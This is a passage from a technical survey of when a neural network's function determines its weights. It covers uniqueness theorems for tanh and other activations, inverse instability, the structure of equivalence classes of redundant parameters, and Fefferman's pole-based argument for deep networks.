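Linear independence doesn't always require poles. Albertini and Sontag, in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, use a purely real argument for networks without biases. They assume that σ is odd and smooth, and that infinitely many of its derivatives at 0 are nonzero. For one input, their first step is to show that σ(b₁x), …, σ(b_h x) are linearly independent if the b_i are positive and distinct. We can check this by differentiating the equation Σ α_i σ(b_i x) = 0 m times at x = 0, which gives

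σ^(m)(0) · Σ α_i b_i^m = 0.

The first factor is nonzero for infinitely many m, so for those m the sum must be zero. If we divide the sum by the m-th power of the largest b_i, every term except that unit's tends to zero as m grows, so that unit's coefficient must be zero. As in the argument from poles, this eliminates the unit with the largest incoming weight first, then the next largest, and so on.

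This calculation fails when the units have biases, because the m-th derivative of σ(b_i x + c_i) at 0 is b_i^m σ^(m)(c_i), and the factor σ^(m)(c_i) differs between units. Using the poles avoids this problem, since a bias only shifts a unit's poles parallel to the real axis.

In *Rational Parametrizations of Neural Networks*, Helmke and Williamson (1992) solved the uniqueness problem algebraically for networks with one hidden layer and almost arbitrary analytic activation functions, by describing the networks through rational functions (ratios of polynomials).

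### Which other activation functions work

The step from linear independence to uniqueness used only one property of tanh, its oddness. So the natural generalization is to take linear independence itself as the assumption. Albertini, Sontag and Maillot extended Sussmann's theorem in 1993 to activation functions with the "independence property". Albertini and Sontag, in *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, define it as follows: for any nonzero b₁, …, b_l and any biases c₁, …, c_l such that no two pairs (b_i, c_i) are equal or opposite, the functions

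1, σ(b₁x + c₁), …, σ(b_l x + c_l)

are linearly independent. For an odd σ with this property, the argument given for tanh carries over word for word.

The pole argument shows that tanh has the independence property. The logistic sigmoid has it too, because it equals ½ + ½ tanh(z/2). ReLU does not, since max(0, 2x) − 2 max(0, x) = 0. Being smooth, bounded and odd is not enough either. The sine function is all three, but

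sin(x + 1) + sin(x − 1) = 2 cos(1) sin(x),

so one sine unit can replace two units that meet none of the four conditions.

The clipped ReLU, ρ(t) = min(1, max(0, t)), fails in a more dramatic way. *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* uses the identity

ρ(t) = ½ρ(2t) + ½ρ(2t − 1)

to replace one unit by two. The first new unit rises from 0 to 1 while t goes from 0 to ½, and the second while t goes from ½ to 1. We can split one of these units again in the same way, and so on, which gives infinitely many different networks for one function. None of them has a unit with zero weights or a duplicated unit.

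Kůrková and Kainen (1994), in *Functionally Equivalent Feedforward Neural Networks*, replaced the independence property with conditions on how an activation function relates to copies of itself. Neruda's *Feed-forward Neural Networks and Minimal Search Space Learning* states their theorem for activation functions that are bounded, not constant, and approach constants at both ends. For such an activation function σ, the network's function determines its weights up to the order of the units if and only if σ is neither "self-affine" nor "affinely recursive".

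Roughly, σ is self-affine if it can be written using one other scaled and shifted copy of itself, and affinely recursive if this takes several copies. The clipped ReLU is bounded and constant at both ends but affinely recursive, so the weights of a clipped ReLU network are not unique. The tanh function is self-affine only because tanh(z) = −tanh(−z). The weights of a tanh network are therefore not unique up to the order of the neurons alone, and the theorem must be adjusted to allow for sign changes, as Neruda notes.

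The independence property nearly restates what the proof needs, so it makes the theorem easy to prove, but one still has to check it for each activation function. Kůrková and Kainen's criterion is necessary and sufficient, but only among functions that level off, which excludes ReLU and polynomials.

*Linear Independence of Generalized Neurons and Related Functions* (2024) gives a complete characterization of when units deeper in a network are linearly independent, for networks of any depth and width with generic analytic activation functions.

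Uniqueness can depend on details of σ too small to see on a graph. In *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019) construct activation functions arbitrarily close to the clipped ReLU for which the weights are unique up to the order of the units, provided no two units in a layer are duplicates and every unit has at least one nonzero incoming weight and one nonzero outgoing weight. The clipped ReLU itself does not have this property. Exact uniqueness therefore tells us little about how much the weights of two networks can differ when their functions are nearly the same.

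### Nearly equal functions can have distant weights

Sussmann's theorem requires exact knowledge of the function, though only on a short interval. Approximate knowledge may not be enough, because the poles lie away from the real axis and functions that nearly agree on the real axis can have quite different poles.

For example, consider the tanh networks

f_n(x) = n tanh(x + 1/n) − n tanh(x).

This is a difference quotient, so as n grows it approaches the derivative of tanh, 1 − tanh²(x). f₁₀₀ and f₂₀₀ are both so close to this limit that they differ by at most about 0.002. Neither network has a redundant unit, so by Sussmann's theorem every two-unit network that computes f₁₀₀ has outgoing weights of size 100, and every one that computes f₂₀₀ has outgoing weights of size 200. The two parameter vectors are therefore at least 141 apart, whatever order and signs we choose for the units.

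The theorem makes this example worse because it rules out any closer choice of weights. In the complex plane, f_n has two poles a distance 1/n apart, with residues n and −n. In the limit they merge into a double pole, which behaves like 1/(x − x₀)². No finite sum of tanh units can have a double pole, so no tanh network with one hidden layer computes the limit function exactly, although two units can approximate it as closely as we like. Kůrková (1994), in *Approximation of Functions by Perceptron Networks with Bounded Number of Hidden Units*, gives the same construction for the logistic sigmoid and credits the observation to Girosi and Poggio.

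*Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018) proves that this kind of failure is general. The realization map is continuous, so a small change in the weights makes a small change in the function. But it is not "inverse stable", because a small change in the function may require a large change in the weights. The proof assumes only that the activation function is not constant and is Lipschitz continuous (its slope is bounded), which is true of every activation function in common use. For each one, there are networks whose functions approach zero uniformly while their weights necessarily grow without bound. A tanh example is n tanh(x + 1/n²) − n tanh(x). At n = 100, its output never exceeds 0.01, but its outgoing weights are 100 and −100.

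Petersen and colleagues point to a possible consequence for training. The loss may be very small while the weights are still far from their optimal values, and since a small loss also leads to small gradient steps, the weights would take a long time to reach those values. Their argument shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often it does.

Bounding the weights removes the most extreme cases. Suppose a sequence of networks has weights below some fixed size and functions that approach that of an irreducible parameter w. Some subsequence of the parameters converges, and because the realization map is continuous, its limit computes the same function as w. By Sussmann's theorem, the limit is then a reordered or sign-flipped copy of w. Neruda writes that the uniqueness results remain valid when two functions agree only approximately. For tanh networks, this is true if the weights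 are bounded in this way, but f₁₀₀ and f₂₀₀ are a counterexample if they are not.

Even with bounded weights, two networks' functions can be much closer than their parameters. The network tanh(x + ε) + tanh(x − ε) is irreducible for every ε > 0, but at ε = 0 its two units are identical and it computes 2 tanh(x). For small ε, its output differs from 2 tanh(x) by at most about 0.77ε², while the nearest two-unit parameters that compute 2 tanh(x) are about 1.4ε away. At ε = 0.01, the functions differ by less than 0.0001 and the parameters by 0.014.

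### Inverse instability in ReLU networks

Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks with the ReLU activation*, study when inverse stability can hold. In their definition, the realization map is (s, α) inverse stable on a set of parameters if, for every parameter w in the set and every function g that some parameter in the set computes, there is a parameter v in the set that computes g and satisfies

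‖v − w‖ ≤ s · ‖g − f_w‖^α,

where f_w is the function of w. The left side is the largest difference between corresponding weights, and the norm on the right measures the distance between the functions. The definition allows for symmetries, since v can be whichever parameter for g lies closest to w.

If the distance between functions is the largest difference in their outputs, the condition fails for ReLU networks. One of their examples has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, between −1 and 1:

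g_k(x) = k max(0, kx₁) − k max(0, kx₁ − x₂/k²).

The output is never larger than 1/k, but in a thin wedge where only the first unit is active, the slope in the x₁ direction is k². Two units with weights of magnitude at most M cannot produce a slope above 2M². At k = 100, the output is at most 0.01 but the slope reaches 10,000, so any two-unit network without biases that computes this function must have a weight of magnitude at least 70.

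Berner and colleagues therefore compare the functions' slopes as well as their values. This excludes the wedge example, but other failures remain. For example, a single unit with incoming weights (r, 0) and outgoing weight 0 computes the zero function. The function max(0, x₂)/k has nearly zero slope for large k, but a single unit can compute it only if its incoming weights point along x₂. Its first incoming weight must then be 0, so the two sets of parameters are at least r apart however large k is.

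They then restrict the parameters to exclude the known causes of failure. Each unit's largest incoming weight and largest outgoing weight must be equal in size, no two units may have incoming weights in the same direction, and a further condition rules out opposite directions. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases, they prove (4, ½) inverse stability on this restricted set. This means that if the slopes of two functions differ by at most 0.0001, some parameter for the second function has every weight within 4 × √0.0001 = 0.04 of the corresponding weight in the given parameter for the first.

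The restriction reduces expressive power only slightly. With two extra constant inputs and one extra hidden unit, the restricted networks can fit any training set at least as well as the unrestricted ones. The restriction also links local minima over parameters to local minima over functions. If no restricted parameter within distance r of a given one has a lower loss, then no function of the restricted networks whose slopes are within r²/16 of the given function's slopes has a lower loss either.

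For tanh networks, the bound on the weights matters because comparing slopes would not be enough. The slopes of f₁₀₀ and f₂₀₀ differ by at most about 0.005, and their higher derivatives are also close, because the limit of f_n is smooth.

### Reducible parameters

Sussmann's theorem excludes reducible parameters because their functions do not determine their weights up to order and sign, but it is still useful for comparing them. Farrugia-Roberts extends Rüger and Ossen's method with an algorithm that first removes redundant units, merging duplicates and moving constants into the output bias, and then fixes signs and sorts. Two parameters compute the same function exactly when the algorithm reduces both to the same result. Removing units discards information, since many settings of the redundant units lead to the same smaller network. Together, these settings form continuous families of equivalent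 parameters.

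## Redundant units and the shape of equivalence classes

The function

f(x) = 0.5 + 2 tanh(x + 1)

needs only one hidden unit. A network with two units can compute it in infinitely many ways, one of which is the earlier example u = (2, 1, 1, 0, 3, −2, 0.5). This equivalence class is small enough to describe completely.

### One spare unit

Any two-unit parameter that computes f is reducible, so it meets at least one of Sussmann's four conditions. Removing or merging a unit then leaves a one-unit network for f. By Sussmann's theorem, its output bias is 0.5 and its unit is (2, 1, 1) or the sign-flipped (−2, −1, −1), in the order (a, b, c). Up to the order and signs of the units, this leaves three forms:

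- (2, 1, 1, 0, b, c, 0.5). The spare unit has zero outgoing weight, and b and c are free. These parameters form a plane.
- (2, 1, 1, a, 0, c, 0.5 − a tanh(c)). The spare unit has zero incoming weight, so it outputs a constant, and the output bias compensates. Here a and c are free, and the parameters form a curved surface.
- (a, 1, 1, 2 − a, 1, 1, 0.5). The units are copies of each other and share the outgoing weight. Only a is free, so the parameters form a line.

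In the first two forms, either unit can be the spare one and the other can have either sign, which gives four planes and four curved surfaces. In the third form, each unit can have either sign, which gives four lines, so the whole class has twelve pieces.

The first plane and the first surface meet where a = 0 and b = 0, along the line (2, 1, 1, 0, 0, c, 0.5). The first plane meets the line of copies at a single point, (2, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0.5), where unit 2, the spare unit, has the same incoming weight and bias as unit 1 but an outgoing weight of zero. Moving along the line of copies from this point shifts the outgoing weight from unit 1 to unit 2 until, at (0, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 0.5), the line meets another plane, on which unit 1 is the spare unit.

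Each plane meets two lines of copies, at (b, c) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and each line meets two planes, so the four planes and four lines form a closed ring. Each plane also meets one curved surface. The surfaces don't touch the lines, because the spare unit's incoming weight is 0 on a surface and 1 or −1 on a line.

The irreducible two-unit parameter w from the earlier sections has a class of eight isolated points, so its class is bounded. The class of f is unbounded (the outgoing weights can be 1,000 and −998, for example). Bioli and colleagues prove a stronger result for irreducible parameters. If the functions of a sequence of tanh networks approach an irreducible network's function on a bounded region, and all the networks have the same number of units, then the weights in the sequence stay bounded.

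### The reduction algorithm line by line

With more spare units, listing the forms by hand becomes tedious. The algorithm of Farrugia-Roberts handles any number of them. It marks units as blank once it has set all three of their weights to zero. Its first stage applies the following rules to units that are not yet blank, until none of them applies:

1. If a_i = 0, set b_i and c_i to zero and mark unit i as blank.
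2. If b_i = 0, add a_i tanh(c_i) to the output bias d and blank unit i.
3. If (b_i, c_i) = (b_j, c_j) for another unit j, add a_i to a_j and blank unit i.
4. If (b_i, c_i) = −(b_j, c_j) for another unit j, subtract a_i from a_j and blank unit i.

The second stage negates all three weights of every remaining unit whose incoming weight is negative. The third sorts the units by decreasing incoming weight, breaks ties by decreasing bias, and puts the blank units last.

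Here is a run on a network with six units, where a dash marks a blank unit:

| Step | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, −1, −1) | (5, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 1) | (1, −3, 2) | (6, 2, 5) | (−6, 2, 5) | −1.023 |
| Rule 2 on unit 3 | (3, −1, −1) | (5, 1, 1) | – | (1, −3, 2) | (6, 2, 5) | (−6, 2, 5) | 0.5 |
| Rule 3 on units 5 and 6 | (3, −1, −1) | (5, 1, 1) | – | (1, −3, 2) | – | (0, 2, 5) | 0.5 |
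| Rule 1 on unit 6 | (3, −1, −1) | (5, 1, 1) | – | (1, −3, 2) | – | – | 0.5 |
| Rule 4 on units 1 and 2 | – | (2, 1, 1) | – | (1, −3, 2) | – | – | 0.5 |
| Negate unit 4 | – | (2, 1, 1) | – | (−1, 3, −2) | – | – | 0.5 |
| Sort | (−1, 3, −2) | (2, 1, 1) | – | – | – | – | 0.5 |

The network computes 0.5 + 2 tanh(x + 1) − tanh(3x − 2), the function of w. Its rank, the smallest number of hidden units that can compute this function, is 2. Units 5 and 6 both have nonzero outgoing weights, but their contributions cancel. This kind of redundancy cannot occur in the two-unit class of f. The algorithm has to merge the two units before rule 1 can remove the merged unit.

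None of these steps changes the function. When the first stage stops, the remaining units meet none of Sussmann's conditions, so two equivalent parameters must have the same remaining units up to order and sign. The other two stages fix the signs and the order. Every remaining incoming weight is nonzero, so its sign is well defined, and no two remaining units have the same incoming weight and bias, so the sorted order is unique. For networks with several inputs, the sign of an incoming weight vector is the sign of its first nonzero coordinate, and sorting uses dictionary order.

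Farrugia-Roberts's *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023) gives a faster version that sorts the units first, so that all copies of a unit are adjacent. Its running time grows as h log h.

### Reversing the algorithm

To find all the parameters equivalent to a given one, Farrugia-Roberts reverses the algorithm. Suppose the final form has r units (α_j, β_j, γ_j) and output bias δ. Each of the h original units either disappeared into the output bias, became part of one of the r final units, or belonged to a group that cancelled. Choose one of these outcomes for each unit, and a sign s_i, which is 1 or −1. Every final unit must receive at least one original unit. The parameters that fit these choices satisfy the following equations:

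- The units that disappear into the output bias have b_i = 0, and d + Σ a_i tanh(c_i) = δ, where the sum runs over these units.
- The units that make up final unit j have s_i(b_i, c_i) = (β_j, γ_j), and their outgoing weights satisfy Σ s_i a_i = α_j.
- The units of a cancelling group all have the same value of s_i(b_i, c_i), and Σ s_i a_i = 0.

The equivalence class is the union of these solution sets over all choices. A unit with zero outgoing weight counts as a cancelling group of one. If no unit is redundant, each choice only assigns an order and signs to the units, so the description reduces to Sussmann's theorem.

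The equations also give the dimension of each piece. In the six-unit example, unit 3 can have any outgoing weight and any bias, which gives two dimensions. Units 1 and 2 can split their combined outgoing weight in any way, which adds one. Units 5 and 6 share an arbitrary incoming weight and bias and have arbitrary but opposite outgoing weights, which adds three. This piece therefore has six dimensions, in a parameter space of nineteen dimensions. The largest pieces of the class, where every spare unit has zero outgoing weight or zero incoming weight, have eight dimensions, two for each spare unit.

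### Why reducible classes are connected

Farrugia-Roberts proves that a path of straight segments connects any two parameters in a reducible class without leaving the class. The path needs only two types of segment.

The first type changes outgoing weights and the output bias. The network's output depends linearly on these, so if the two ends of the segment compute the same function, every point between them does too. The second type changes the incoming weights and biases of units whose outgoing weights are zero, so these changes don't affect the output.

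With these segments, a unit can move into a blank one. For example, the units (2, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) can swap places in three steps. The first step changes the blank unit to (0, 1, 1). The second shifts the outgoing weight across, which gives (0, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 1). The third changes the first unit to (0, 0, 0). Halfway through the shift, both units are (1, 1, 1), and their outputs still sum to 2 tanh(x + 1).

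Two such moves, one of them with reversed signs, flip the sign of a unit. Three moves swap two units, using the blank one as temporary storage. Rules 1 to 4 also correspond to one or two segments each. Every reducible parameter therefore has a path to its final form, and through it to every other parameter in its class. An irreducible parameter has no blank unit, so its copies are isolated from one another.

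Going through the final form may take many segments, but at most seven are necessary if the rank is no more than half the number of units. The shorter path performs many changes at once and alternates between the two types of segment. For example, this path flips the sign of unit 1 in the two-unit class of f while unit 2 starts and ends as the same constant unit:

| After segment | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | d |
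|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 1, 1) | (3, 0, 1) | −1.785 |
| 1 | (2, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 1) | 0.5 |
| 4 | (0, −1, −1) | (2, 1, 1) | 0.5 |
| 5 | (−2, −1, −1) | (0, 1, 1) | 0.5 |
| 6 | (−2, −1, −1) | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 |
| 7 | (−2, −1, −1) | (3, 0, 1) | −1.785 |

In a larger network, segment 1 removes all the redundant outgoing weights together. Segments 2 and 3 copy units into temporary storage, segments 4 and 5 move them to their final positions, and segments 6 and 7 restore the redundant weights of the target parameter. A unit needs storage if its position is in use both before and after the rearrangement. The storage positions must be free both before and after, and there are always enough of them if at least half the units are spare.

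No path with fewer segments connects the two parameters in the table. They lie on curved surfaces that meet opposite planes of the ring, so any path between them has to cross a surface, a plane, a line, a plane, a line, a plane and a surface. No straight segment can cross two of these seven pieces, so the path needs at least seven segments.

### Building the same sets by adding units

*Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Fukumizu and Amari, 1999) arrives at these sets from the opposite direction, by describing all the ways to add one unit to a small tanh network without changing its function. With L inputs, giving the new unit zero outgoing weight produces a plane of L + 1 dimensions, giving it zero incoming weights produces a curved two-dimensional surface, and splitting an existing unit produces a line. The rest of the class consists of reordered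 and sign-flipped copies of these sets.

*Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (Fukumizu et al., 2019) extends these constructions to several added units and to deep networks, including ReLU networks.

In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) count the pieces that make up an equivalence class. They study networks without biases and do not include sign flips, so a unit is redundant only if it copies another unit or belongs to a group of units whose contributions cancel. Under these assumptions, all the pieces are flat.

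Suppose an irreducible network has two units and we add a third. If the new unit has zero outgoing weight, the three different units can be ordered in 3! = 6 ways. If it copies one of the two units, there are 2 choices of unit and 3 arrangements for each, which gives 6 more. The equivalence class therefore has 12 pieces. The same calculation for adding a fourth unit to an irreducible network of three gives 24 + 36 = 60 pieces.

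For general widths, let G(r, m) be the number of ways to assign m units to r different roles so that every role is filled:

G(r, m) = Σ (−1)^(r−i) C(r, i) i^m, i = 1, …, r,

where C(r, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from r. If u of the m units belong to cancelling groups, there are C(m, u) ways to choose them and B(u) ways to divide them into groups, where B(1) = 1, B(2) = 2 and B(3) = 5. The total number of pieces is

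T(r, m) = G(r, m) + Σ C(m, u) G(r, m − u) B(u), u = 1, …, m − r.

If a function needs three hidden units, the parameter settings that compute it form 6 isolated points at width 3, 60 pieces at width 4, 450 at width 5 and 3,120 at width 6. From width 4 on, the pieces are all connected. In a deep network, adding one unit to every hidden layer is enough to connect the isolated points.

### Redundancies that depend on the activation function

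Copies and cancelling groups work for any activation function. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) states that these two constructions generate all the redundancy it considers for arbitrary activations.

 Particular activation functions add further possibilities, as tanh does with its sign flips.

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, catalogue these cases. One arises when the activation is the sum of an even function and a linear one. Softplus, σ(z) = ln(1 + e^z), is a smooth example, since σ(z) − σ(−z) = z. It follows that

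σ(x) + σ(2x) + σ(−3x) = σ(−x) + σ(−2x) + σ(3x),

because the difference between the two sides is x + 2x − 3x = 0. Flipping the incoming weights of all three units preserves the function, but flipping just one does not. This is a hidden symmetry, because it requires the linear parts to cancel.

Redundant units can also give two networks that compute the same function very different hidden activations. A unit whose outgoing weights are all zero can respond to the input in any way without affecting the output. Theiss and colleagues compare networks by the dot products between their hidden activations for each pair of inputs, a common measure in neuroscience and machine learning. They show that these dot products can be nearly uncorrelated between networks with the same function. Under certain conditions, choosing the parameters with the smallest norm removes this ambiguity.

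### Why a set of measure zero can matter

Reducible parameters have no volume, but a training path may have to cross them. In a tanh network with one input and one output, flipping the signs of unit i's weights leaves the sign of a_i b_i unchanged. That sign can change along a continuous path only if a_i or b_i passes through zero, where the parameter is reducible. Bioli and colleagues prove that the functions of irreducible networks with h units therefore form h + 1 separate regions, one for each possible number of units with a_i b_i > 0. With more inputs or outputs there is only one region, because a weight vector can change direction without passing through zero.

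Reducible parameters can also slow training. Fukumizu and Amari start at a critical point of a smaller network's loss, where all the derivatives are zero, and split a unit with outgoing weights a into two copies with outgoing weights ta and (1 − t)a. The derivatives with respect to the copies' incoming weights and biases are t and 1 − t times the original ones, and those with respect to the outgoing weights are unchanged, so all of them are still zero. Varying t therefore gives a line of critical points of the larger network's loss.

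If the original point is a local minimum with positive curvature in every direction, a matrix of second derivatives determines which points on the line are local minima and which are saddle points, from which the loss can still decrease. When the matrix is positive definite, the points with 0 < t < 1 are local minima and the others are saddles. When it is negative definite, the local minima are the points with t < 0 or t > 1. When it has eigenvalues of both signs, every point on the line is a saddle. During training with noisy gradients, the parameters can drift along the segment of local minima for a long time before they reach the saddles and escape, which produces a plateau in the loss. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006) also link plateaus to such singular parameters.

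Local minima of this kind may be less common in networks with several outputs. Fukumizu and colleagues show that copying a unit in such networks turns a minimum into a saddle under fairly weak conditions, unless the smaller network has zero training error.

Şimşek and colleagues compare the number of these critical sets with the number of pieces that make up the global minimum. If a function needs 100 units and the network has 101, each critical point of a 99-unit network produces about 24 times as many critical sets as there are pieces of the global minimum. In much wider networks, the pieces of the global minimum outnumber the critical sets. This agrees with their experiments on data generated by a network of width 4, where networks of width 5 reached a global minimum from only some of 50 random starting points and networks of width 45 did so consistently. The count alone does not explain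 this result, because it does not determine how many starting points lead to each piece.

Training can also end at reducible parameters. In another experiment, Şimşek and colleagues trained 50 networks of width 10 on data from a network of width 4, and all of them reached a loss below 10^−16. Every one of the 500 hidden units either copied one of the original four or belonged to a cancelling group. The experiment shows that gradient training can find reducible solutions when they fit perfectly, as they could here because a four-unit network generated the data. It does not show that training on ordinary data leads to them.

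There is some evidence that training leads more realistic networks to parameters with redundant units. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) reports that the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small sample of the data, attracts deep networks to parameters with vanishing or duplicated units, and that more noise strengthens the attraction. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) reports that subspaces associated with sign flips of units within one layer account for about 99.2% of the observed destinations of training runs of the image network VGG-12. A sign flip leaves a parameter unchanged only if all the weights of the flipped units are zero.

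Two units with identical weights also have identical gradients, so they stay identical throughout training. Şimşek and colleagues prove that under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, units that start out different never become identical in finite time, although they can approach each other indefinitely. A trained network is therefore more likely to lie near a reducible parameter than exactly on one.

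### Detecting nearby reducible parameters

Farrugia-Roberts measures this nearness with the proximate rank, the lowest rank of any parameter that differs from the given one by at most ε in every weight. A low proximate rank means that a smaller network computes nearly the same function.

A simple algorithm gives an upper bound on the number of units needed. It removes units whose incoming weights are within ε of zero, groups units whose incoming weights and biases are within ε of those of the group's first member, and ignores groups whose total outgoing weight is small enough to cancel. But the bound can be too high. For example, if ε = 0.1 and two units have equal biases, outgoing weights of 1, and incoming weights of 1 and 1.15, the algorithm keeps them apart because their incoming weights differ by more than 0.1. Changing both incoming weights to 1.075 makes the units identical, so one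 unit is enough.

Finding the best grouping amounts to covering points in a plane with as few squares of side 2ε as possible. Each unit is a point whose coordinates are its incoming weight and bias, and all the units in one square can merge at its center. Farrugia-Roberts proves that deciding whether r squares suffice is NP-complete. The proof arranges points so that r squares suffice exactly when a given logical formula can be true. When the points become units with large enough weights, merging is the only way to lower the rank, so deciding whether the proximate rank is at most r is also NP-complete. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, but computing the exact rank takes little more than sorting the units.

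The hardness result concerns the worst case, and its proof uses specially constructed parameters. Farrugia-Roberts notes that k-means clustering is also NP-complete, but a simple algorithm often works well in practice. Even the crude upper bound is useful, since a low value proves that the network is approximately compressible.

A network with a high proximate rank may still be compressible. On positive inputs, the unit tanh(x + 10) differs from the constant 1 by less than 0.00000001, so the output bias could replace it on those inputs. But its incoming and outgoing weights are both 1, far from zero, so it does not lower the proximate rank for small ε. Farrugia-Roberts leaves open how much of the compressibility of trained networks comes from nearby reducible parameters. Casper and colleagues provided some encouraging evidence in 2021, when they found many units with weak or correlated outputs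 in trained networks and could remove or merge them with little loss of performance.

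## Uniqueness in deep networks with smooth activations

In a network with one hidden layer, every unit computes a stretched and shifted copy of the same curve, and the output is a weighted sum of these copies. A tanh unit in a second hidden layer computes something less uniform,

tanh(Σ w_k tanh(b_k·x + c_k) + e),

whose shape depends on all the weights before it. The first-layer weights b_k and c_k affect the output only through functions like this one. A uniqueness theorem for deep networks therefore has to show that sums of such functions cannot imitate one another, and also that each function determines the smaller network inside it.

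### Fefferman's theorem

Fefferman and Markel announced a uniqueness theorem for fully connected networks of any depth that apply tanh in every layer, including the output layer, and Fefferman proved it in full in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (1994). If two such networks compute the same function and both meet certain conditions, then they have the same number of layers and the same number of units in each layer, and they differ only by permutations and sign flips of hidden units.

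As noted earlier, the weights and biases must be nonzero, the biases within a layer must differ in absolute value, and the ratio of two weights leaving the same unit must not equal certain fractions. Vlačić and Bölcskei give the largest excluded denominator as 100h², where h is the width of the layer the weights lead to. For a layer of two units, this is 400, which excludes every ratio with at most two decimal places, such as 1.37 = 137/100. The conditions exclude only a set of measure zero, but Vlačić and Bölcskei object that practitioners would hardly call the remaining networks generic, because a single zero bias or missing connection violates the conditions.

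The proof extends the pole argument for one hidden layer. It works with one output at a time and varies only one input coordinate, so every unit becomes a function of a single complex variable t. The poles of a first-layer unit are evenly spaced on a line. A second-layer unit has infinitely many poles near each of those poles.

Take g(t) = tanh(2 tanh(t)) as an example. The inner unit has a pole at t₀ = iπ/2 ≈ 1.571i, and near it 2 tanh(t) behaves like 2/(t − t₀). As t approaches t₀, this grows without limit and passes through iπ(m + ½) for infinitely many integers m. At each of these values the outer tanh has a pole. The poles of g on the imaginary axis below t₀ are at

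0.666i, 1.169i, 1.321i, 1.391i, …

and they accumulate at 1.571i. The inner unit's pole is therefore visible in the output as a limit point of other poles.

The spacing of the poles determines the outer weight up to sign. The reciprocals of their distances from t₀ are 1.105, 2.491, 4.010 and 5.558. The gaps between consecutive values are 1.386, 1.519 and 1.547, and they tend to π/2. In general, the limiting gap is π divided by the absolute value of the product of the outer weight and the inner unit's residue. The residue here is 1, so the outer weight is 2 or −2.

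For a deeper network, we take the set of all singularities of the output, then its limit points, then the limit points of those, and so on until nothing is left. The number of nonempty sets is the number of tanh layers. The last nonempty set contains the poles of the first-layer units, which determine that layer's width and weights. Around one of these poles, the reciprocals of the distances to the points of the preceding set form several families, each almost evenly spaced. Each family belongs to one second-layer unit, so the number of families gives the second layer's width, and the spacing within each family gives the layer's weights up to sign. Repeating this step recovers the rest of the network layer by layer.

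The condition on fractions ensures that we can separate the families. For example, the odd integers and the even integers together form the set of all integers, so we could not tell these two families from one. We can, however, separate the integers from the multiples of √2.

Two units in a layer may also share a pole, and their contributions to the next layer may cancel there, so the singularity can disappear from the output. Fefferman's conditions do not rule this out, so the full proof has to work with families that are only approximately complete.

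### Rewriting networks with affine symmetries

Fefferman and Markel suggested looking for minimal conditions. *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* finds them for tanh by way of a more general question: which identities of an activation function allow us to rewrite a network? An affine symmetry of σ is a finite relation

Σ α_s σ(β_s t + γ_s) = ζ for all t,

where ζ is a constant. The relation must also be minimal, meaning that no proper subset of its terms is linearly dependent together with the constant function 1.

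For tanh, linear independence leaves very few possibilities. Any relation must contain two terms whose pairs (β, γ) are equal or opposite, and two such terms already form a relation, so a minimal relation has no others. Equal pairs give only the trivial relation in which a term cancels itself. Opposite pairs give

tanh(βt + γ) + tanh(−βt − γ) = 0.

ReLU has more affine symmetries. Positive homogeneity gives max(0, st) − s·max(0, t) = 0 for s > 0. Another follows from max(0, t) − max(0, −t) = t. If we subtract the same identity at t + 1, the right-hand side becomes t − (t + 1), so

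max(0, t) − max(0, −t) − max(0, t + 1) + max(0, −t − 1) = −1.

This relation is minimal. The slope of the sum changes at 0 unless the slope changes of the two terms that bend there cancel, and the same holds at −1. Each such pair then sums to a linear function, which only the other pair can cancel.

To rewrite a network, let K be the total input to some unit, including its bias. An affine symmetry holds for every t, so it also holds for t = K, however complicated a function of x this is. The tanh relation replaces tanh(K) by −tanh(−K), which is a sign flip. The four-term ReLU relation gives

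max(0, K) = max(0, −K) + max(0, K + 1) − max(0, −K − 1) − 1,

so three units can replace one, and the next layer's biases absorb the constant. At K = 2, for example, the right-hand side is 0 + 3 − 0 − 1 = 2.

The main theorem concerns networks in which every unit has a path to the output and no affine symmetry allows us to remove a unit. Any two such networks with the same function are connected by a chain of these rewrites if and only if the only such network that computes the zero function is the one without hidden units. This condition is necessary because a network without hidden units has nothing to rewrite, so no chain can connect it to another network that computes zero. It is sufficient because, if two networks compute the same function but no chain connects them, their difference leads to such a network with hidden units that computes zero.

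For tanh, it remains to show that no nontrivial network of this kind computes the zero function. For networks with one input, the proof shows by induction on depth that the function always has a pole, so it cannot be zero. As in Fefferman's argument, poles of the last units cluster around the poles of their inputs, so the function could lack poles only if these clusters cancelled. That would require the inputs of two units, suitably scaled, to differ by a constant. Subtracting them would usually give a shallower network with constant output, which the induction rules out. In the remaining case, the units have proportional incoming weights, and the argument for one hidden layer applies. For networks with several inputs, the proof reduces to the one-input case by fixing inputs one at a time at well-chosen constants.

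The resulting theorem for tanh covers networks of any depth and any pattern of connections, including ones that skip layers. The function determines the network up to permutations and sign flips if two conditions hold. Every unit must depend on the input and have a path to the output, and no two units may have the same incoming connections with weights and biases that are all equal or all negated. Zero biases and simple fractions are allowed. The theorem also applies to the logistic sigmoid, whose affine symmetry σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1 has a nonzero constant, and to many infinite sums of shifted tanh curves.

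It does not apply to ReLU. The two-layer network

max(0, −max(0, t))

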